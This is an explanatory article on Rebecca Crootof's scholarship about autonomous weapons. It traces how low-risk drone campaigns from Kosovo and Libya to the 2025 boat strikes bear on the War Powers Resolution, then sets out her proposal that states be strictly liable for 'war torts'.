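# Rebecca Crootof's "War, Responsibility, and Killer Robots" and the later war torts proposal

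## Congress, the President and low-risk wars before 2015

"War, Responsibility, and Killer Robots" is a 2015 law review article by the American law professor Rebecca Crootof about how weapons that choose their own targets might affect the constitutional power to take the United States to war. Crootof teaches at the University of Richmond School of Law and works on technology law, international law and torts (civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim compensation). Her faculty profile lists a law degree and a doctorate from Yale. In 2024 she was the first visiting scholar for ethical, legal and societal implications at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

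Rebecca Crootof's work on autonomous weapons addresses two separate questions of responsibility. *War, Responsibility, and Killer Robots* (2015) concerns who is responsible for the decision to fight. In the United States, this is a matter of constitutional law, and the answer is Congress, the President or, in practice, sometimes nobody. *War Torts* (2016) covers who is responsible under international law when a weapon unlawfully kills civilians during the fighting.

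### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Another of Crootof's 2015 articles, *The Killer Robots Are Here*, defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon system that is "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" based on information it gathers and constraints programmed in advance. Engaging a target means attacking it. A weapon is autonomous under this definition if no human has to take an affirmative action before it uses lethal force against a specific target.

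An ordinary remotely piloted drone fails that test because a human crew picks the target and fires. Crootof calls a drone semi-autonomous if it can suggest a target but must wait for an operator's approval. The same aircraft would be autonomous if it could select and attack targets after launch with no human involvement. The classification depends on capability, so a system that could fire on its own remains autonomous even while its operators run it in a more restricted mode.

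By this definition, autonomous weapons were already in service in 2015. Crootof pointed to Israeli and British missiles that find their own targets after launch, Chinese and Russian sea mines that determine when to release a torpedo and at which target, and systems that Israel, Russia and South Korea reportedly used to patrol borders and bases. Most writers disagreed. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, which wanted a ban, wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and leading opponents of a ban agreed. Much of this disagreement is about which weapons count as autonomous. The US Department of Defense classed some missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous because people had set the limits within which they search. Crootof replied that any autonomous weapon will operate within limits that people have set.

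The American campaigns in Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011 matter here because of how government lawyers interpreted wars that put few Americans in danger. Neither campaign tested the law on autonomous weapons, because the drones that American forces flew were remotely piloted.

### The war power and the 1973 Resolution

The Constitution divides the power to go to war between Congress and the President. Congress declares war, raises the armed forces and controls the money, and the President commands the forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's report *The War Powers Resolution*, there is general agreement that the President may use force to repel an attack on the United States. There has long been dispute over whether the President may send forces into a hostile situation abroad without asking Congress.

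Congress tried to regulate the matter near the end of the Vietnam War. It passed the War Powers Resolution on November 7, 1973, over President Richard Nixon's veto, and despite its name the Resolution is a binding statute. It works in steps:

1. The President must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent.
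2. If the President sends them in without a declaration of war or other authorization, a report to Congress is due within 48 hours.
3. A 60-day limit runs from the day the President submits that report or the day it was due, whichever is earlier. Failing to report therefore does not stop the clock.
4. At the end of the 60 days the President must stop using the forces, unless Congress has declared war, authorized the action or extended the period, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. The President can take up to 30 more days by certifying that the safety of the troops requires it while they withdraw.

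Congress also gave itself the power to order forces home at any time by concurrent resolution, a vote of both chambers that needs no presidential signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", on which that power depends. Bridgeman, Pomper and colleagues explain in *Policy Roundtable* that Congress can now force an unwilling President to withdraw forces only with a majority large enough to override a veto.

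The 60-day limit depends on the word "hostilities", which the statute does not define. The House committee's report described the word as somewhat broader than "armed conflict". It could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired, if there was a clear and present danger of fighting. Two years later, lawyers at the State and Defense Departments told Congress that the executive branch understood the word to mean a situation in which American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. This reading is much narrower and depends largely on whether anyone is shooting back.

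Presidents have also avoided conceding that the time limit has begun. They submitted 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, and the Congressional Research Service found that only one cited the clause that triggers the limit. That report, on the 1975 rescue of the merchant ship *Mayaguez*, reached Congress after the operation had ended.

In *War and Responsibility* (1993), the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely put much of the blame on Congress. In Crootof's summary, Ely argued that Congress had "willingly and cravenly surrendered" its role of determining when, and how far, the United States fights. Ely did not blame Congress alone. A passage quoted in Druck's *Droning On* (2012) attributes the Resolution's failure to "presidential defiance, congressional irresolution, and judicial abstention". Congress is irresolute because few members want to cast a hard vote on a war when they can leave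 the decision and the blame to the President.

Ely cared about this principle because, in his account, the framers held that no single person should be able to take the nation into war and so risk everyone's lives, especially those of the young. Given his phrasing, a reader could take the principle to matter less when few American lives are at stake. The executive branch's lawyers later moved partway toward that view, though with their own arguments.

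### Kosovo, 1999

On March 24, 1999, President Bill Clinton and other NATO countries began air strikes on Yugoslavia to stop Slobodan Milosevic's ethnic cleansing in Kosovo. Congress had not authorized the strikes, which lasted 78 days, past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. According to *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018), a book chapter on how new ways of fighting affect the war power, American aircraft flew 23,208 of some 37,000 sorties. The United States had no combat casualties, and there were between 480 and 530 casualties among Yugoslav civilians.

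Drones played a small part in this. The Predator, Hunter and Pioneer sent back live video and helped find targets, but they carried out no strikes. Aircrews did the bombing, and Yugoslav air defenses fired more than 700 missiles at NATO's planes. No Americans died in combat, although the campaign exposed them to fire.

The House of Representatives voted inconsistently on the campaign. A resolution authorizing the air strikes failed on a 213–213 tie. The House rejected a declaration of war by 427–2 and, by a large majority, Representative Tom Campbell's proposal to withdraw the forces. It voted 249–180 to block money for ground troops. Congress then passed a $12.9 billion emergency spending bill for the campaign.

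The administration based its legal defense on that bill. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by paying for it and that Clinton had therefore respected the 60-day limit. But the Resolution itself prohibits inferring authorization from a spending bill. Campbell sued to enforce the Resolution and lost.

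The Clinton administration's answer on the 60-day limit in 1999 rested on funding. The low risk to American troops mattered politically. Clinton still had the deaths of American soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993 in mind when he chose an air war, and the House's one firm refusal was over ground troops. Low risk became part of the legal case for Kosovo only later, when another administration needed a precedent.

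### Libya, 2011

American, French and British forces began air strikes in Libya on March 19, 2011, as Muammar Qadhafi's army prepared to retake Benghazi. The UN Security Council had authorized force to protect civilians, but the US Congress had not authorized the operation. President Barack Obama sent his report to Congress (2011) within the 48-hour deadline, "consistent with the War Powers Resolution", and cited his own constitutional powers as the authority for the operation. NATO had taken over by April 4, and later that month the United States announced that it was sending armed Predator drones. The strikes continued past May 20, the 60th day after Obama's report, without authorization from Congress.

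Over the roughly seven-month Libya campaign, American drones launched 145 strikes, almost half the American total, and did most of the spotting for manned strikes. The White House's *United States Activities in Libya* (2011), sent to Congress on June 15, mentioned "occasional strikes by unmanned Predator UAVs" and stressed that allies were flying three-quarters of all sorties. Both descriptions can be true, since 145 strikes over the months when armed drones were available comes to five or six a week, which is few compared with Kosovo but still a steady use of force.

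As in 1999, the House neither ended the operation nor authorized it. On June 3 it rejected, 148–265, a resolution by Representative Dennis Kucinich to remove American forces within 15 days. It then adopted, 268–145, a resolution by Speaker John Boehner stating that Obama had offered no compelling rationale and asking for one within 14 days. On June 24 it refused to authorize the operation, 123–295, and voted down a measure for limited funding. Kucinich sued, but the judge dismissed the case for lack of standing, meaning that Kucinich was not entitled to bring it.

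These votes fit Ely's thesis, but congressional leaders' statements at the time fit it better. Two days before the House took up his resolution of complaint, Boehner said the administration had legally met the War Powers Resolution's requirements. Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid said the law did not apply to Libya. Senator John Kerry, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, gave the reason: "No American is being shot at."

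#### The constitutional argument: not a "war"

The administration faced two legal questions in Libya, which different officials dealt with at different times: whether the Constitution required Obama to get Congress's approval before starting, and whether the War Powers Resolution required the operation to stop after 60 days. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher (2011) examined them separately in his testimony *Libya and War Powers*. They need separate treatment because it is possible to accept the administration's answer to one and reject its answer to the other.

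Caroline Krass of the Office of Legal Counsel answered the constitutional question in the Justice Department's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011), an opinion dated April 1 that recorded advice given before the strikes. She first asked whether the operation served an important national interest, and found that it served two, regional stability and the credibility of the Security Council. She then asked whether the operation's expected "nature, scope, and duration" would make it a war in the constitutional sense. A war in that sense would generally require a prolonged and substantial engagement, typically with "exposure of U.S. military personnel to significant risk over a substantial period".

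Risk to Americans is thus part of the test, as a typical sign of "war", but Krass wrote that no single factor decides the matter. Krass also relied on the limited mission and the absence of any aim to conquer territory. The same office had found no "war" in plans to send up to 20,000 troops to Haiti in 1994 and about 20,000 to Bosnia in 1995. Krass added Kosovo to these precedents, as an air campaign that avoided the risks of escalation and the difficulties of withdrawal that come with ground troops.

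The 2018 chapter says drones and contractors made this argument possible, and reads the opinion as using Kosovo to excuse the President from the War Powers Resolution as well. The opinion doesn't support either point very well. Krass judged the risk low because there were no ground troops, and armed Predators joined the operation later. She cited the Resolution only as evidence that Congress accepts some unilateral presidential action, and did not decide whether the 60-day limit would apply.

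#### The statutory argument: not "hostilities"

By June the administration had to answer that question. The Justice Department had accepted in 1980 that Congress may impose such a limit, and Obama's lawyers stood by that view, so they had to argue about the meaning of "hostilities" rather than call the limit unconstitutional. In its June 15 report, as quoted in JURIST's *Obama releases report justifying actions and cost in Libya* (2011), the administration denied that the operation involved sustained fighting, exchanges of fire, ground troops, or American casualties or a serious threat of them. According to the 2018 chapter, it took this position over the objections of the Office of Legal Counsel.

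Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the full defense before the Senate on June 28. In his testimony, *Libya and War Powers* (2011), he argued that four limits together took Libya outside the 60-day rule: a limited mission in support of NATO, limited exposure of American forces, limited risk of escalation, and limited military means. He added that the conclusion might have been different if any of the four had been missing. On exposure, he argued that the Congress of 1973 had worried mainly about the safety of American troops and about wars they could not easily leave. He listed earlier cases in which administrations had not applied the 60-day limit even though Americans were dying, including Lebanon and Grenada in 1983 and Somalia in 1993.

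Krass treated Kosovo as a precedent that Libya resembled, while Koh contrasted Libya with Kosovo, a far larger campaign in which American forces delivered over 23,000 weapons. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because Krass and Koh were answering different questions. But Koh's argument could not have covered Kosovo unless he gave up the fourth limit.

The weakest point in Koh's case appears in his written answers to Senator Richard Lugar, *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011). Koh agreed that American forces were in an "armed conflict" in Libya under international law. Lugar had reminded him that the House committee chose "hostilities" because it was the broader term. Koh replied that the statute does not define the word and that practice has tied its meaning to the facts of each case, "particularly the expected dangers that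 confront U.S. forces". On that reading, a country can bomb another in an armed conflict without being in hostilities, provided its own forces are safe enough.

The argument depends on more than the risk to American forces, though the 2018 chapter comes close to reducing it to that when it sums up the reasoning as no American blood, no warfare. Koh's fourth limit concerns the violence American forces inflict, so a drone campaign on the scale of Kosovo should fail the test even if every pilot worked remotely. But replacing aircrews with drones clearly helps satisfy the limit on exposure, and probably the one on escalation too, since the death or capture of Americans can cause a small war to grow.

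Druck argued in 2012 that when machines take the risks, voters, legislators and judges lose much of their reason to restrain a President. The history only partly supports this. Presidents sidestepped the War Powers Resolution in Grenada and Somalia despite American deaths, so Congress could be passive even without drones. But Congress itself declared the 60-day clause in operation only once, over Lebanon in 1983, after attacks there had killed American marines.

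It is also debatable how far Libya counts as a precedent. The 2018 chapter treats it as groundwork for later claims that a low-casualty operation needs no approval from Congress. Bridgeman and Pomper, who both served in the Obama administration, think even that administration came to regard it as an outlier. When American aircraft and drones began striking the Islamic State in August 2014, government lawyers relied on the authorizations Congress had passed years earlier for the fight against Al Qaeda and the war in Iraq, rather than arguing that the campaign was too safe to need approval. They did so even though Al Qaeda and the Islamic State were by then fighting each other in Syria.

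## The 2015 article: autonomous weapons and the decision to go to war

"War, Responsibility, and Killer Robots" begins with Ely's complaint that Congress gave up its role in decisions about war. In the abstract, Crootof adds that since Ely wrote, presidents have kept committing troops without Congress's explicit approval, and that Congress and the courts rarely challenge them. She also notes that the Defense Department called more autonomy in weapons a "high priority" and that its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* laid out 25 years of work on uncrewed systems. One of the ultimate goals was to "[t]ake the 'man' out of unmanned". Crootof asks how increasingly autonomous weapons might affect the constitutional war power.

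Other scholars have given their own answers to that question, and those answers should not be attributed to Crootof's article.

Many of them start from the political damage a President suffers if troops sent into danger die. FPRI (2019), an American foreign-policy think tank, argued that autonomous weapons are changing this calculation. Laura Dickinson's *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* argues that low casualties make it easier for a President to act alone, and that government lawyers can then cite them as evidence that the operation is too small to need Congress's approval. Dickinson says contractors also keep the count low, because official casualty figures leave them out. A 24-hour patrol by an armed Predator or Reaper takes up to 350 people, many of them contractors.

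Dickinson relies almost entirely on evidence from remotely piloted aircraft and acknowledges in the chapter that most drones are not autonomous. Remote control already keeps the pilot safe, so autonomy adds little protection. But a shortage of pilots can limit the scale of a campaign, and autonomy could remove that limit. In 2015, during the fight against the Islamic State, demand for drones was so high that the US Air Force announced a crisis of "pilot fatigue". Weapons that find their own targets still need mechanics and analysts, but a President could use many more of them with the same number of pilots.

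### A 90-day campaign with nobody aboard

The War Powers Resolution might fail in the following hypothetical case. Suppose a President, without asking Congress, sends 40 uncrewed Navy vessels into a hostile country's coastal waters to sink its warships. Officers set the search area and the types of ship to attack. After launch, the vessels pick individual targets and fire without human approval, which makes them autonomous by Crootof's definition. Sailors launch and repair them at a port in a neighboring country, out of the enemy's reach. The enemy shoots back and destroys several vessels. The attacks continue for 90 days without a vote in Congress.

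#### Has the President introduced "armed forces"?

The Resolution applies when the President introduces "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities. Eric Talbot Jensen (2014), in *Future War and the War Powers Resolution*, argued that this phrase means people. One clause of the Resolution defines "introduction" to include assigning "members of such armed forces" to accompany a foreign army. In the 1973 debates, supporters of the bill talked about "troops" and "sons". Presidents have since treated "boots on the ground" as the test, and Jensen found no executive branch statement that using armed drones counts as introducing armed forces. On this reading, the 40 vessels are only equipment, and the President does not have to report to Congress.

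Government lawyers would probably choose that reading, but the text does not require it. Federal law defines the armed forces as the military services themselves, including the Navy, and a navy consists of ships as well as sailors. The clause about "members" is only an example of what introduction includes. Jensen acknowledges two more counterarguments. A 1966 treaty with South Korea distinguished "United States armed forces" from their "members", so the drafters of the Resolution could have done the same. The Resolution also requires no report on some deployments that are not meant to start a fight, such as supply and training missions, which suggests that Congress wanted to protect both the troops and its own role in starting wars. The speeches about sons are weaker evidence than Jensen takes them to be, since legislators in 1973 were not thinking of robot fleets and so were not trying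 to exclude them.

Jensen also reads too much into Libya. President Obama did report the operation, and the dispute was about the 60-day limit, but the article treats him as having decided that the operation triggered no duty to report.

#### Are there "hostilities"?

The answer depends on which definition the President's lawyers use. The vessels easily meet the House committee's 1973 description, which covered more than armed conflict. They may also meet the narrower definition that government lawyers gave in 1975, "exchanges of fire" between American and enemy units, because the enemy is firing back. To avoid that result, a lawyer would have to argue that a vessel with nobody aboard is not a unit.

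Koh's four limits from 2011 are harder to apply. The campaign satisfies the limit on exposure because no Americans are exposed. Jensen thought the four factors "tailor-made" for a President who favors drones, but his main example was strikes in places like Yemen, where the local government had consented and the risk of escalation was low. Sinking a hostile state's navy clearly risks escalation, and three months of attacks are hardly a limited use of military means. If government lawyers applied Koh's test as he stated it, with all four limits considered together, they would have trouble excusing this campaign.

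#### Does the 60-day limit run?

If the vessels count as armed forces in hostilities, the President must report by day 2 and stop the campaign by day 62, so its last 28 days would be unlawful. The 30-day extension for a safe withdrawal would not help much, because with nobody aboard, the President would have to claim that the vessels themselves are forces in need of protection, which contradicts the earlier denial that they were forces.

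A President could also take a middle position, accepting that the vessels are armed forces and reporting their arrival, but denying that the 60-day limit applies. Sending armed forces "equipped for combat" into foreign waters requires a report even if there are no hostilities, but only the duty to report hostilities starts the 60-day limit.

Even a clear violation might never reach a judge. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members of Congress generally cannot sue over a loss of political power, and lower courts relied on it to dismiss Representative Campbell's suit over Kosovo. Jensen concludes that the 60-day limit has probably lost its force and concentrates on the duty to report. The article goes too far when it says that most constitutional scholars assume the limit is unconstitutional. *Raines* was about who may sue and did not decide whether the limit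 is constitutional.

### Jensen's amendment

Jensen proposed two changes to the Resolution. The first would extend it from armed forces to armed forces "personnel, supplies or capabilities", and would apply when the President introduces or "effectuates" them. The word "effectuates" is meant to cover weapons that lie dormant after they are placed, such as malicious software in a foreign network. The second change would add actions that "violate the sovereignty of a foreign nation" to the hostilities clause, so that a small attack would require a report even if nobody called it hostilities.

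The amendment would settle the case of the 40 vessels, because they are a military capability and they enter another country's waters to attack it. It would be less effective in one of Jensen's own examples, in which an allied government asks for help against insurgents and the President sends 100 armed drones, flown by pilots in Nevada. The ally has consented, so nobody has violated its sovereignty. The President would still have to report sending combat equipment into foreign airspace, but could avoid the 60-day limit by continuing to deny that there were hostilities.

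Jensen rejected simpler proposals because they also depend on people being in danger or on someone ordering an attack. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, had suggested requiring notice whenever the President approves special rules of engagement for a mission, meaning orders that permit force beyond self-defense. Corn's idea works because a President who withheld such orders would endanger the troops. Jensen pointed out that a President who sends machines instead doesn't face this pressure. Julia Chen, another legal scholar, proposed covering "all offensive strikes", which would miss a defensive system that automatically strikes back when attacked.

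### Drones as ordinary weapons

Some writers think the weapon makes little difference. Jeremy Rabkin and Yoo (2017), in *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives*, compare drones to artillery, bombers and ballistic missiles, all of which kill from a distance. They add that land mines have long killed without anyone choosing a particular victim. They argue that if robots aim better than people, fewer soldiers and civilians will die, and governments should welcome these weapons. They were answering critics such as the security analyst Lawrence Korb and the robotics writer P. W. Singer, who feared that robots would make war seem easy.

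This argument concerns how armies fight and does not settle who decides whether they fight at all. A precise weapon may reduce the deaths in each attack and still increase the number of attacks. Rabkin and Yoo cite an estimate of 389 American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015, with only 11 of them before January 2008. The rise is consistent with Singer's worry, but it does not show what the United States would have done without drones. The country might have sent bombers or done nothing.

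The essay does not discuss Congress. John Yoo has addressed the war power elsewhere. According to Corn's summary, he believes that a President may start hostilities unless Congress has passed a law against it. On that view, a weapon that helps Presidents avoid Congress creates no constitutional problem, because they do not need its approval.

Corn (2017), in *Drone warfare and the erosion of traditional limits on war powers*, accepts half of the ordinary-weapon argument, that a drone is just another weapon to a commander. Missiles and snipers can also hit a target precisely, but a drone can watch it for hours first and then attack with almost no risk to the operator. Corn argues that this combination changes the political calculation for a President. If a wanted enemy appears for an hour, the President risks more by letting the target escape than by failing to tell Congress. Congress is also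 unlikely to question an operation it barely notices.

Corn has a higher opinion of the War Powers Resolution than Jensen does. By Corn's count, only two American campaigns had passed 60 days without express authorization as of 2017, and presidents routinely notified Congress of their operations even while insisting that the law did not bind them. Corn feared that drones would weaken this habit of consultation and that presidents would reuse the Libya argument, which Corn calls the "de minimis risk" theory, under which the Resolution does not apply if the risk to Americans is small enough.

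### Leaving the decision to a machine

In all these arguments, a President makes the decision to attack. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, asks whether a President could leave that decision to a machine. In a passage excerpted in Practice Source's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, Deeks starts from cases in which presidents delegate national security decisions to military officials, then considers whether they delegate in the same way to an autonomous system that acts in self-defense. One example is a nuclear command system that determines on its own when to launch in response to what looks like an imminent attack.

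Deeks worries that delegation can weaken civilian command of the military, that the President's agent may not do what the President would have wanted, and that outsiders may be unable to tell who made a particular decision. Deeks also asks whether Congress may limit such delegations or, if not, at least require the President to report them.

Suppose instead that the 40 vessels are only patrolling, with instructions to fire if they detect an attack. One of them mistakes a foreign patrol boat's maneuver for an attack and sinks it, and the other navy retaliates. The United States is now in a fight that nobody in Washington chose that day. The Resolution directs the President to consult Congress before sending forces into hostilities, but here the useful time to consult was weeks earlier, when officials approved the instructions.

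One could reply that the President did decide, by approving the instructions. Human commanders also act on standing orders, and the United States has long let them use force in self-defense. Rebecca Ingber argues in *The Insidious War Powers Status Quo* that the executive branch already disperses the power to use force to the "outer limbs of the bureaucracy", where the public cannot easily see it. But a commander can ask for new orders when a situation looks odd and explain the choice to Congress afterward.

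The extent of the concern depends on what the machine is allowed to do. According to Dickinson, more than 30 countries already use systems that automatically defend vehicles and bases, typically by shooting down incoming rockets and shells. Operators may have only a moment to stop these systems. Destroying a shell in flight is unlikely to start a war, but in Deeks's nuclear example, a computer would take over the gravest decision a President can make.

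### The boat strikes of 2025

The low-risk argument came up again in 2025, in a dispute that did not depend on autonomous weapons. In early September, President Donald Trump ordered a drone strike on a boat, killing 11 people. The administration alleged that members of the gang Tren de Aragua were using the boat to smuggle drugs to the United States. In *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*, Blaine Ravert (2026) counts at least 15 more boat strikes by November 11, with more than 60 people killed.

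On November 3, 2025, the administration declared that the strikes were not "hostilities", according to Ravert, who cites an article published that day in *The Hill*. A report on the first strike was due within 48 hours, so the 60-day limit would have expired around the same time, in the first days of November.

According to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group that opposes the strikes, the administration claimed that the boat strikes were part of an armed conflict but did not amount to hostilities, because American personnel faced little risk. Koh had drawn the same distinction over Libya, but the safety of Americans was only one of his four limits. Relying on American safety alone would extend the argument to any campaign against people who cannot shoot back, and to all 90 days of the hypothetical naval campaign, however many ships the vessels sank.

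Koh's test also required lawyers to consider escalation. American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, after a buildup in the Caribbean. His capture shows that the safety of the people firing the missiles is a poor guide to where a confrontation may lead, though it does not prove that the boat strikes caused the operation.

In rebuttal, FCNL argues that the framers left the President only a limited power to use force in defense, with no exception for attacks that are safe for Americans. It also argues that, given the House committee's broad reading of "hostilities", it is hard to see how a country could be in an armed conflict without them. Finally, it notes that Congress has applied the word to operations with little risk to American troops. In resolutions passed in 2019 and 2020, Congress treated as hostilities the refueling of other countries' aircraft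 in flight during the war in Yemen and the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, respectively.

Finally, FCNL points out that presidents have reported low-risk strikes under the War Powers Resolution. Its examples are the 1998 strikes in Afghanistan and Sudan, the 2016 strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, and the 2017 and 2018 strikes on Syria's government. This is weaker evidence than the committee report, because presidents word such reports to avoid conceding that the 60-day limit applies. But the presidents' reports do show that earlier administrations thought Congress should hear about strikes that put few Americans in danger.

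FCNL has the better case on the text and history, but the executive branch has had the advantage in practice. Ingber describes how its lawyers regularly exploit legal ambiguity to defend a President's power to act alone, and an undefined word such as "hostilities" makes this easy. Jensen's amendment would not have fixed this problem. The boats were in international waters, so the strikes did not clearly violate any country's sovereignty, and the argument would still have been about what "hostilities" means.

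FCNL lists two other ways around the 60-day limit. Administrations have treated a series of attacks on the same enemy as separate events, each with its own 60 days, a practice critics call "salami slicing". They have also argued that forces already stationed in an area were never "introduced" into hostilities. Autonomous vessels could make the second argument easier, since a government could leave them on patrol for months before authorizing them to attack.

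Operations against Iran show another limit of the 60-day rule. In June 2025 Trump ordered the bombing of three Iranian nuclear facilities. A single raid ends long before the 60 days run out, so the question is whether the President needed Congress's approval beforehand. Earlier, after the killing of Soleimani, both chambers passed a measure directing Trump to end hostilities against Iran, but he vetoed it. Ma, in *The War Powers Resolution and the Concept of Hostilities*, notes that this was only the second time both chambers had passed a measure invoking the Resolution to limit a President's use of force. In November 2025, while the boat strikes continued, the Senate rejected a bipartisan resolution to block military action against Venezuela.

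## The 2016 proposal: making states pay for unlawful harm

A weapon can kill the wrong people even in a war that Congress has approved. Crootof took up that problem in *War Torts*, which opens with an armed robot boat that torpedoes a cruise ship and a ground robot that kills everyone in a village. Crootof then asks what would have followed if an autonomous weapon had shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. Crootof argues that if nobody intended such deaths or knowingly risked them, international criminal law could not hold anyone guilty, and that the state that fielded the weapon should pay instead.

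### Why nobody is guilty

A war crime is a serious violation of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, for which an individual is criminally liable. The person must have acted willfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines a reckless person as one who isn't certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Ordinary carelessness is not enough. The treaty behind the International Criminal Court generally sets a higher standard than recklessness, requiring intent and knowledge.

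Crootof next argues that autonomous weapons will eventually commit serious violations that nobody intended. Teams write millions of lines of code that no single member fully knows, and no test can cover every situation a weapon will encounter. Enemies will also try to hack or fool the weapons. Crootof relies on "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable, given enough time, in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. The theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, so an autonomous weapon could make fewer mistakes than soldiers do and still eventually destroy a village by accident.

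Criminal law can deal with some of these disasters. A programmer who designs a weapon to kill civilians is guilty of a war crime, and so is a commander who recklessly sends a weapon into a city when it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The accountability gap arises in what Crootof calls the hard case, where the weapon commits a serious violation but nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, though somebody may have been careless.

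Direct liability covers people who commit, plan or order a crime. In the hard case, the operator, programmer and manufacturer did none of these willfully, and the machine has no intentions.

Prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates. They would have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, that the superior had effective control over the subordinate and knew or had reason to know of the crime, and that the superior failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. These requirements are hard to apply when the subordinate is a weapon. A weapon cannot act willfully, so it commits no crime for the superior to prevent. Nobody can punish it, and it may fire too fast for anyone to stop it. To meet the knowledge requirement, the superior must have received some alarming information. Crootof argues that a general awareness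 that these weapons can be unpredictable shouldn't count, because by that standard commanders would always be on notice that human soldiers might break the law.

The lack of a crime is the decisive obstacle. Whether the commander had knowledge and control depends more on the facts. A commander who keeps using a model after repeated reports that it attacks ambulances has ample notice, but is probably reckless and therefore directly liable anyway.

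### Why not punish negligence, or ban the weapons?

The most common proposal is to punish people who should have foreseen the harm. Geoffrey Corn, for example, proposed "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who acquire a weapon would be responsible for foreseeable failures in its legal review. Crootof rejects all such proposals because she thinks they amount to a crime of negligence. Criminal law is for conduct that society wants to eliminate, but the law permits some unintended civilian deaths in war. If negligence were enough for a war crime, Crootof writes, "every commander would be a war criminal", and the label would lose its force. A rule limited to autonomous weapons would also spread to other weapons, because it is hard to justify prosecuting an officer for carelessness with one weapon and not another.

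The prediction about commanders is overstated, because negligence means falling short of reasonable care, and not every commander does. Crootof notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands already allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. A better reason to doubt this repair is that it would close only part of the gap, since nobody is negligent if engineers tested the weapon properly and the commander used it sensibly.

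Requiring "meaningful human control" over every weapon has the same problem. It would identify the person in charge, but a well-tested weapon could still kill the wrong people after a trained operator made an informed decision to use it.

Crootof also thought a ban was unlikely to succeed, because autonomous weapons offer armed forces distance, accuracy and lethality together. They are harder to jam than remotely piloted aircraft, and one person can supervise several. By April 2016, 14 governments had called for a ban on "fully" autonomous weapons. Crootof dismissed them as "hardly military or technological powerhouses", although one of them, Pakistan, has nuclear weapons. Crootof also thought a ban might do harm if machines that feel no fear, anger or fatigue turn out to treat civilians better than soldiers do.

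### What a war tort is

Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of international humanitarian law that gives rise to state responsibility. The same act can also be a war crime, just as an assault can lead to both a prosecution and a lawsuit.

Under the long-established law of state responsibility, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then make full reparation, which can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgment or a formal apology. Until the twentieth century, states were the usual defendants for violations of the laws of war. Crootof argues that the rise of criminal trials since Nuremberg has obscured this responsibility but has not abolished it.

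Attributing the harm to a state is meant to be easy. Lawyers disagree about whether an autonomous weapon is more like a rifle or a soldier, but the state that fields it is responsible either way, because a state answers both for what its soldiers do and for how its forces use their rifles. Attribution is harder if an armed group fields the weapon, as it already is with ordinary weapons.

Crootof adds a name ("war torts"), a standard of liability and a place to sue. The name has a practical purpose, because Crootof infers from the case of Iran Air flight 655 that states may object more to being blamed than to paying, and that they might accept a duty to pay for "torts" if it did not brand them as criminals. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* mislabeled the airliner as an F-14 fighter. Aegis can select and attack targets by itself, but it was running in a semi-autonomous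 mode, and the crew approved the shot. All 290 people on board died. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States settled for $61.8 million without admitting fault.

The United States also paid about $32 million between 2001 and early 2007 to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq. These payments show some willingness to compensate, but they were voluntary, and the government decided whom to pay and how much without accepting a duty to pay.

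### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a state would owe compensation without proof that anyone was careless. Crootof gives two main reasons for applying this standard to autonomous weapons. First, victims could almost never prove which programmer, manufacturer or officer had made a mistake, or that the mistake caused the harm. Second, under a negligence rule, a state that took reasonable care would owe nothing, however often it used the weapon, so victims would bear the cost of every faultless accident. Strict liability makes the state pay for each one, which gives it a reason to guard the weapon against hackers, keep it away from civilians and use it less. The state could still defend itself by proving that a victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

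In a footnote, Crootof suggests that raising the financial cost of military action might offset the tendency of autonomous weapons to make force "easier" to use, and she cites her 2015 article for that concern.

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but a war tort still requires a violation of international humanitarian law. That law permits attacks that kill some civilians if they are aimed at a military target and the expected harm is not excessive, so a civilian's death does not prove that an attack was unlawful. The victim's family might have to show what the weapon was aimed at and what its operators expected, and the state holds that evidence.

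The rule could also discourage states from choosing safer weapons. Crootof would hold them strictly liable for autonomous weapons but suggests that negligence may be the better standard when other weapons malfunction. A state would therefore face the stricter rule for using an autonomous weapon even if it killed fewer civilians than the alternative. Crootof leaves open whether states should eventually pay for all war torts.

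### Where victims could sue

Crootof compares the situation with the Industrial Revolution, when machines began to injure large numbers of people who had no contract with the machines' owners. Modern tort law developed to handle these "stranger cases". It let useful but dangerous activities continue while making someone pay for the injuries.

The comparison explains why victims need such a law better than how they would get one. Unlike a factory owner, a state can often refuse to be sued. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved consent. In 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its jurisdiction in general, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. Crootof also mentions a discouraging precedent. Governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, but few have entered into force.

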